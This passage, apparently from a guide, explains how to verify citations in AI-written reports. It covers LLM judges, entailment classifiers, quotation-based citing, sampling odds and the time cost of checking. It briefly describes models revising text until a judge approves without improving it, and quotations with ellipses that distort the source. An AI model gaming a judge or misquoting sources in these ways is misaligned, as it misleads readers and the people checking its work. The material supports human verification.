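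High citation recall and precision don't mean that the answers are right, because a search can find good support for a statement that has little to do with the question. Wang and colleagues had a small model answer yes-or-no medical questions, then attached three documents to each statement. When the model also received documents before answering, its accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, but citation recall fell from 59% to 49% and precision from 53% to 43%.

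### Entailment classifiers and LLM judges

One text entails another if a person who reads the first would conclude that the second is true. A classifier trained on textual entailment estimates how likely a passage is to entail a claim, contradict it or do neither. Such classifiers are often small and cheap to run, but they don't output reasons for their results. An LLM judge costs more to run but can generate an explanation.

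*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested software on claims from seven datasets, half of them supported by their sources and half not. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80% on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Random guessing would score about 50%.

The overall scores hide a difference in the kinds of mistake. These rates, calculated from the paper's results, are for 600 claims written by AI search engines:

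| | Unsupported claims wrongly passed | Supported claims wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| **T5-XXL-TRUE, an entailment classifier** | 32% | 31% |
| **The same classifier, trained further on citations** | 19% | 17% |
| **GPT-4, answering directly** | 66% | 7% |
| **GPT-4, reasoning first** | 39% | 17% |
| **GPT-3.5, trained on citations** | 13% | 23% |

When it answered directly, GPT-4 judged two-thirds of the unsupported claims to be supported, so it would have made the search engines look much better than they were. Telling GPT-3.5 to check every detail reduced that kind of mistake, but mostly by replacing it with the opposite one, rejecting claims that the source did support.

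The team also read 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In 66% of them, the model had missed a detail or failed to draw the right inference. For example, one source described a party leader who fell out of favour with the regime, and GPT-3.5 classified this as support for the claim that he became a traitor. Another 26.8% arose because the people who labelled the claims had seen the whole web page, while the model was given only extracts.

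The 2025 test results from Seo and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o1 scored 88.7 on macro-F1 when the instructions included nine worked examples, while MiniCheck, a small model trained to check whether sources support claims, scored 81.2. The gap was wider on a set of complex claims that includes financial tables, where o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3. Training another small model on claims that need several steps of reasoning raised its score on that set from 58.5 to 66.0.

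### When the human labels are wrong

Seo and colleagues also examined the labels that such tests treat as correct. They had four language models judge 1,749 items. When a model disagreed with the human label and gave a convincing reason, two of the researchers reviewed the item, which took about four minutes. Of the 344 items they reviewed, 117 (6.7% of the full set) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous item, the claim mentioned the "Red Devils" and the document mentioned "United". A football fan would accept this as support, but someone who didn't know the nickname might not.

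Even a perfect checker would score only 89% on such a test if its answers differed from the labels on every mislabelled item and half of the ambiguous ones.

After the cleaning, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine models, while o1 rose from third to second. The cleaning method may have contributed to these changes, because the researchers reviewed only items where a large language model had disagreed with the label. An item that both the models and the original label got wrong would have stayed in the test, and similar models would still get credit for the wrong answer.

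### How closely do newer judges match people?

Some recent automated judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Peerify* (2026), a study of claims in peer reviews, automatic labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims. The main judge in *Verifiable by Construction*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matched two of the paper's authors on 91.4% and 88.6% of 70 claims, and the authors matched each other on 91.4%. Whenever the judge disagreed with an author, the judge was stricter. Both authors accepted all 30 claims that it had marked as fully supported.

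The judge doesn't have to be a leading model if the task is well defined. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, for five kinds of judgment about citations. The model's agreement with the majority verdict of three people, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

Raw agreement can mislead when most claims are sound. For *EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI system for public debate about data centres, pairs of researchers labelled 185 claims, and two LLM judges rated the same ones. The last column and the bottom row below are calculated from the study's totals, assuming that each label was simply "supported" or "unsupported":

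| | Claims flagged as unsupported | Agreement with the researchers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 3.8% | 90.0% | 0.20 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 13.5% | 85.1% | 0.27 |
| **Another researcher** | 9.5% | 88.6% | 0.34 |
| **A judge that passes everything** | 0% | 90.5% | 0 |

GPT-4o appears to agree with the researchers more often than they agree with each other, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree with them even more often. Judging by the totals, GPT-4o shared only 6 of the researchers' 35 flags, while GPT-6 Astra shared 15. The researchers also disagreed a lot about which claims were bad. Of the 28 claims that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 7.

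Some LLM judges are too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and an LLM judge agreed 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, or about a quarter of all claims, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. Excluding one system's claims, many of which were hard to interpret, raised agreement to 75%.

Other models are stricter than people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it judged overstatement more strictly. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient.

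A system's published support rate depends partly on which person or model judged it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, quotations fully supported 73.5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the judge, but 53.6% when Grok 4.3 was. Judges can disagree more on difficult material. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two people and two LLMs rated 100 biomedical answers, many of them hard cases. At least three of the four judges gave the same rating for evidence on only 45% of the answers.

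*BibAgent* reports the highest scores, but they should be read with the most caution. Li, Lin and colleagues built a test of 6,350 bad citations by having a language model misrepresent 254 real papers in five ways, such as reversing a finding or applying it to the wrong population. With the full papers available, BibAgent running on GPT-5 scored 98.8%, compared with 92.1% for GPT-5 alone reading the whole paper. With the papers withheld, BibAgent scored 80.3%, compared with 36.2% for GPT-5 with web search.

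BibAgent had three attempts at each citation, and one correct verdict with the right explanation counted as a success. If the attempts were independent, a checker that succeeded only 77% of the time on a single attempt would score 98.8% over three (1 − 0.23³). The test contained no sound citations, so it can't show how often BibAgent would flag a sound citation as faulty. The paywall results may also overstate how well BibAgent would do on ordinary papers, because the 254 papers were the most-cited recent articles in leading journals, and fewer other papers discuss an ordinary one.

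### Can a model check its own kind?

A model that misreads a source while writing may misread it the same way while checking. Researchers also worry that a model used as a judge will favour text that the same model wrote. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) raised this concern early, because GPT-4 had graded answers from a Microsoft search engine that also ran on GPT-4. GPT-4 scored about 85% as a grader, and the paper warned against drawing strong conclusions from that score.

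*Verifiable by Construction* found no evidence of such favouritism. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated its own answers 4.9 points higher than GPT-5-mini rated them, but it also rated most models' answers higher than GPT-5-mini did, and the gap was wider for two Gemini models.

Shared mistakes are a bigger concern, and models from different companies make them too. Judging by their scores in the tests by Seo and colleagues, o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each got about 14% of the unambiguous items wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 24% of those items. They disagreed on only 14.7%, which implies that both were wrong on about 7% of the items, or about half of the items each model got wrong.

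If judges typically share mistakes, adding a second one helps less than it seems to. Suppose two judges each pass 20% of unsupported claims. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% of unsupported claims would get past both, but if half of each judge's mistakes were shared, 10% would. Flagging a claim whenever either judge objects also wrongly flags more supported claims. Asking one model several times, as BibAgent does, removes random slips but not a misreading that the model makes every time.

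When a model revises its text until a judge approves, the judge's scores can rise without the text improving. *ScientistCrew* cites research in which repeated self-criticism had this effect.

People can recheck a sample of a judge's verdicts to see which way it errs. Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 citations. A person rechecks 100 of those and finds 8 unsupported, then rechecks 50 of the 200 failures and finds 15 sound. The corrected estimate of sound citations is (800 × 0.92) + (200 × 0.30) = 796, close to the judge's 800. Yet about 124 of the verdicts are wrong, because the judge passed about 64 unsupported citations and failed about 60 sound ones.

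Errors partly cancelled out like this in *LLMpedia*, where the experts' totals were fairly close to the judge's even though they disagreed on many individual cases. A judge can therefore be good enough to estimate a system's support rate but unreliable for checking a single citation.

### Making the model quote its source

A system can also make its citations easier to check as it writes them. The model can quote the passage that supports each claim, or give its exact position in the source, instead of linking to a whole page. Onweller and colleagues mention an Anthropic feature that gives the position to the exact character. Ordinary software can then confirm that the passage exists, since that check requires no judgment.

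A model may cite more accurately if it selects the quotation before writing the claim, because it can then base the claim on the evidence instead of looking for a quotation that fits. *Verifiable by Construction* instructed models to write the claim first, so its results don't show how well the other order works. The closest evidence comes from Hirsch and colleagues, whose test system cited more accurately when it wrote from original extracts instead of notes.

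The wording of the instructions matters as well. *Verifiable by Construction* originally asked for a short quotation. The researchers then asked for a quotation that supports every point of the claim. These are the shares of all claims that a genuine quotation fully supported:

| | Short quotation (average of three runs) | Quotation for every point (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | 79.9% | 88.6% |
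| **GPT-5.4** | 78.4% | 88.2% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 70.7% | 82.7% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| **Kimi K3** | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 13.0% | 8.3% |

Across all 14 models, the average gain was about 7 points, and quotations became 27% longer. GPT-4.1-mini did worse because fewer of its claims came with a genuine quotation. Shorter claims also help. Quotations fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's claims under 25 words but only 28% of those 35 words or longer.

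A claim can misrepresent its source even when it quotes the source accurately. Some claims in the study changed "should" to "must", extended advice for diabetic patients to everyone, or presented an association as a cause. A program that only checks whether the quoted words appear in the source will miss these errors, because the quotations are real.

Quotations can also omit words that change the meaning. The study's software accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appeared in the source in the same order. Suppose Marrowby's annual report contains the sentence "Revenue grew 12% in Europe but fell 3% across the group in 2025." A model could quote it as "Revenue grew 12% … across the group in 2025," and the software would accept it. The LLM judge probably would too, because it had no access to the source. A reader who sees the full sentence will notice the problem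 at once, so a system that displays quotations should also show the surrounding text.

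## How should a person check a cited analysis, and what does it cost?

To check a citation properly, someone has to open the source and compare it with the claim. Few people can do this for every citation in an AI-written report. According to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), reports of only 1,500 to 4,000 words from one AI research assistant typically had 74 to 78 in-text citations. A checker therefore needs a procedure for checking a single citation and a way to choose which ones to check.

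### Checking one citation

1. Open the source itself. If the link fails, search for the title. Kang and colleagues, who checked medical references by hand, tried PubMed first, then Crossref, Google Scholar and the Chinese database CNKI. For a dead web page, try the Wayback Machine.
2. Find the passage that should support the claim and read the text around it. If the evidence is in a table, read the row and column headings too.
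3. Compare the number, the unit, the date or period, and the population or jurisdiction. Compare the strength of the wording as well, since "may" easily becomes "does".
4. If the source took the fact from somewhere else, follow it back to the original and compare again.
5. Check that the source still stands.
6. Record the result.

If a paywall blocks the first step, the result is "not checked", which is different from a pass.

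Many errors survive a quick look because the right words or numbers appear on the page. *GhostCite* reports a survey in which 86.7% of researchers who use AI tools said they always verify the references these tools supply. The paper's abstract contains a similar figure, 87.2%, but that is the share of researchers who use AI tools at all. Someone who searched the abstract for "87" would find the wrong figure. Populations are also easy to confuse. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, one AI answer about tooth decay described a trial in three-year-olds, but the children were in elementary school.

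The fourth step matters because a condition can disappear as authors copy from one another. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, give the example of a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction to narcotic drugs was rare among hospital patients with no history of addiction. Authors have often cited it as evidence that opioids are not addictive, and a 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned the restriction to hospitals. A checker who stopped at one of those later papers would find the claim without the restriction.

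Reference details can be wrong in the same way. *GhostCite* found 16 papers that cited a well-known machine learning paper under the same wrong title. The error may have come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Even a reference copied from a reputable site therefore needs checking against the paper itself.

The record can be short. This one is for the misread growth rate in the invented Marrowby Pumps valuation:

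| | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Revenue is growing 12% a year |
| **Source** | Marrowby annual report 2025, page 14 |
| **Passage** | "Revenue has grown 12% since 2023" |
| **Existence** | Real and correctly described |
| **Support** | No: the 12% covers two years, so the annual rate is 5.8% |
| **Status** | No restatement found on 3 December 2026 |
| **Action** | Correct the rate and redo the valuation |
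| **Checked by** | A. Reader |

Without a record of the check, the next reader has to start again. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but everyone who verifies it has to reconstruct it. If the record includes the page number and the quoted passage, a second person can confirm the result above in a minute or two.

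### Checking that the source still stands

A person checking a medical paper should look at the publisher's current page, because a copy saved before a retraction won't show the notice. PubMed also marks retracted articles, and the Retraction Watch database, free through Crossref, lists retractions across all fields. The person should also look for corrections and "expressions of concern", in which editors warn of a possible problem. For a clinical guideline, they should look for a newer edition. A chatbot without web access can't replace these checks, since the models Thelwall tested mostly failed to recognise retracted articles.

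Lawyers check a court judgment with Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw. Both list later decisions that cite the case and flag those that may have weakened it. A flag is a reason to read the later decision, because a court can overrule a case on one point and leave the rest intact. According to UNC Law Library, both databases have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same volume and page number, so the checker should also make sure that the case name matches.

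A company's next annual report normally repeats the previous year's figures beside the new ones and labels any the company has restated. In the United States, a listed company that decides investors should no longer rely on its earlier accounts must announce this on Form 8-K, under Item 4.02. It may then file an amended annual report (Form 10-K/A). Both filings are free on EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's database.

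### Which claims to check first

A useful question is what the reader would do differently if the claim were false. For the Marrowby report, the answers might look like this:

| Claim | If it is false | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue is growing 12% a year** | "Buy" becomes "sell" | Check fully, then ask a second person to check |
| **The company is worth £308 million** (no citation) | "Buy" becomes "sell" | Redo the calculation and check its inputs |
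| **Hospitals are the main customers** | The discussion of risk changes | Check fully |
| **The company was founded in 1961** | Nothing | Check only if it comes up in a random sample |

Academic reviewers already check some citations more carefully than others. Fang and colleagues surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience and found that they put more effort into checking citations for a paper's methods than citations for background. But in interviews before the survey, one reviewer said they wouldn't check a paper's account of related work if it all seemed reasonable. That rule is risky for AI-written text, where false claims usually seem reasonable, so it is safer to rank claims by their consequences.

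The second row of the table shows why a checker should start from a list of claims, not the list of references. The decision can depend on a claim that has no citation, and such a claim is easy to miss because there is no link to click. Some of the Asta reports labelled these claims "LLM memory", meaning that the model wrote them without retrieved evidence. Other systems may give no warning. If an uncited claim matters, the checker can find a source for it, redo the calculation or label it as the author's opinion. Otherwise, the checker should remove the claim.

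### What a clean sample shows

Checking a random sample of the remaining citations gives some idea of the quality of the whole report, but a small sample easily misses rare errors. Suppose that 2 of 45 references are fabricated and someone checks 10 at random. The first reference they pick has a 43 in 45 chance of being sound, the next has a 42 in 44 chance, and so on:

43/45 × 42/44 × … × 34/36 = 0.60

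So there is a 60% chance of missing both. The chance falls slowly as the sample grows:

| References checked | Chance of missing both fabrications |
|---|---|
| **5** | 79% |
| **10** | 60% |
| **20** | 30% |
| **30** | 11% |
| **35** | 4.5% |

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give the general formula. If *f* of *n* claims are bad and a person checks *b* of them, the chance of finding none is

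C(*n* − *f*, *b*) ÷ C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *n*. They then ask how much a clean sample should raise a reader's confidence. Suppose the reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the list of 45 contains two fabrications or none. After 10 clean checks, the chance that it contains none is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.60), or about 62%. That is only a little better than the 50% the reader started with.

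A clean sample is better evidence against widespread errors than against rare ones. If 11 of the 45 references were fabricated, a reader who checked 10 at random would miss all of them only 4% of the time, so a reader who finds none can be fairly confident that fewer than 11 are fabricated. Citations that don't support their claims are usually common enough to show up in a small sample. If 80% of citations support their claims, which is typical of the better research products, 9 of the 45 would not, and a reader who checked 10 would find at least one of them 92% of the time.

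A person who finds a bad citation should check more of the list. Two bad citations in a sample of 10 suggest about nine in the whole list, so correcting only those two would probably leave most of the errors.

Longer reports need more checks if the number of errors stays the same. Bańka and Chudziak ran experiments on sets of claims already known to be true or false. When two claims were bad, five random checks missed both 22% of the time in a set of 10 and 88% of the time in a set of 80. A reader who starts at 50% confidence that the text is free of errors and wants to reach 80% would have to check 5 of 10 claims, or 40 of 80, and find no errors. Length matters much less if the errors grow in proportion to it. When one claim in five was bad, confidence after five clean checks fell only from 82% to 76% as the text grew from 10 claims to 80.

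All of this assumes that the checker makes no mistakes and picks references at random. Checking the first ten instead could make a list look more accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues found that models got the first two references in a list right most often.

### Do people check?

The *GhostCite* survey suggests that people check less than they say. These are its main results, from 94 valid responses:

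| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **AI users who say they always verify a reference from AI, even if it looks perfect** | 65 of 75 | 87% |
| **Researchers who have copied a reference entry from the internet without checking it** | 39 of 94 | 41% |
| **Reviewers who only skim the reference list or don't check it** | 23 of 30 | 77% |

The paper suggests that respondents may have exaggerated their diligence. The first two rows can both be true, because a person could check every reference from AI and still have copied an entry from a publisher's website. Of the 39 who had copied one, 26 said they did so rarely. The 87% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 25 of the 75 AI users said they don't use language models to find references. At least 15 of the 65 who "always verify" were therefore describing something they don't normally do. The team also excluded three people who said both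 that they often copied entries unchecked and that they verified every detail.

In the survey by Fang and colleagues, 88% of respondents named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations, 63% had trouble finding the exact passage, and 40% couldn't always get access to the source. Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may care about citations more than most.

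There is less evidence about people without professional training. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 descriptions on Reddit of using AI for legal problems. Most didn't mention any checking, though some of the posters may have checked anyway. A minority compared answers from several models, but the models may share the same mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, some participants checked its answer by asking the same chatbot.

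The form of the evidence affects how quickly and accurately people check a claim. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer. People checked faster with the paragraphs than with the full article, and with similar accuracy. The explanations were also quick to use, but people who relied on them caught fewer errors.

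The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who could see the evidence were good at judging AI fact-checks, with or without an explanation. A checker should therefore ask for the passage and read it before any explanation. For complicated claims, Irons and colleagues suggest that reading the full document may be safer.

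### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. The argument is that AI systems cannot tell whether their output is true, and lawyers have a strict duty not to mislead the court, so they must verify everything manually. Any gain in efficiency therefore brings a correspondingly greater need to verify. Yuvaraj's shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), presents this claim as a hypothesis.

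*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that lawyers already check everything, including memos from junior colleagues. It argues that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing, even with verification. It also points out that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long verification takes, although it offers none itself.

A lawyer commenting below that article points out that a real case turns up as soon as someone looks for it, but someone looking for a fake one can't be sure when to stop. The same problem arose in *GhostCite*, where 16 people took about a month to check 2,530 references that the software couldn't match. If they worked on nothing else, they spent about an hour on each reference.

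Whether checking cancels out the saving depends on a few quantities:

time saved = time to write without AI − time to draft with AI − (citations checked × time per check)

Suppose a report with 78 citations would take 20 hours to research and write by hand and one hour with AI. At 5 minutes per citation, checking them all takes 6.5 hours and the author saves 12.5 hours overall. At 15 minutes each, checking takes 19.5 hours and the author loses half an hour. These times are invented, but they show how Yuvaraj and the critic could both be right about different kinds of work. A lawyer has to read each judgment anyway, so AI saves little of that time, while someone who only has to compare a figure with a highlighted paragraph can check it quickly.

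The measured times are consistent with this, but none of them is conclusive. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models* (2025), two of the three tasks in a medical systematic review took people about 50 and 30 hours. The models that completed them needed 30 minutes or less, but much of their work was average or poor, and the comparison doesn't include the time to correct it. The 10 to 60 minutes that reviewers spent on each answer to a contextual question does measure checking time, but the models date from 2023 and often gave no citations.

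Two other studies looked at people working with AI on larger projects. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 authors logged about 46.5 hours writing and editing a climate report, and its references grew from 26 in the AI draft to 67. Those hours cover all the writing, so the time spent on checking alone is unknown. In *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026), users of a data extraction system preferred checking fields that AI had filled in to filling them in by hand. One estimated that the work would go twice as fast, and another that it took one month instead of two or three. These impressions give some support to the view that checking takes less time than doing the work from scratch.

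Software can speed up the mechanical part of checking citations. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports that an AI system audited 916 references in about 90 minutes and flagged retracted articles. A person still has to examine the flagged references and read the sources behind the important claims.

If checking costs too much, people may keep using AI and stop checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts this because the cost of producing work with AI is falling quickly, while the cost of human verification is not. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check because the penalties for not checking are worse than the cost of checking, but hundreds of court cases show that many lawyers don't.

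Checking selectively is a reasonable compromise. In the example above, the author could check the 15 most important citations and 10 of the others at random. At 15 minutes each, that takes 6.25 hours and still saves almost 13, but it leaves 53 citations unchecked.

### Who should check and sign

The person who signs the analysis should open the sources behind the most important claims, because that person will have to answer for them and reviewers usually won't catch citation errors. In the *GhostCite* survey, 91.5% of researchers said that authors are primarily responsible for making sure references are genuine, and only 3.2% named reviewers.

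The checker also needs to know the subject. In the survey by Fang and colleagues, 43% of respondents said that unfamiliarity with a field made citations hard to verify. A junior colleague can confirm that a trial exists and copy the relevant passage, but a clinician should decide whether the trial's results apply to the patients in question. A lawyer should decide whether a judgment applies, and an analyst who understands the accounts should decide whether a figure means what the report claims.

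A second person should check any claim that could change the decision, without seeing the first person's verdict. In the study by Kang and colleagues, two reviewers initially classified only 80.9% of references the same way, though the task was mostly to decide whether each source existed. Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder, so a second opinion is probably more useful there.

A second signature adds nothing if each signer assumes the other checked, as happened in *Withers*. The sign-off should state who checked what. For the report with 78 citations, it could read: "I opened the sources for the 15 claims marked as critical and for 10 others chosen at random. Nobody has checked the other 53."
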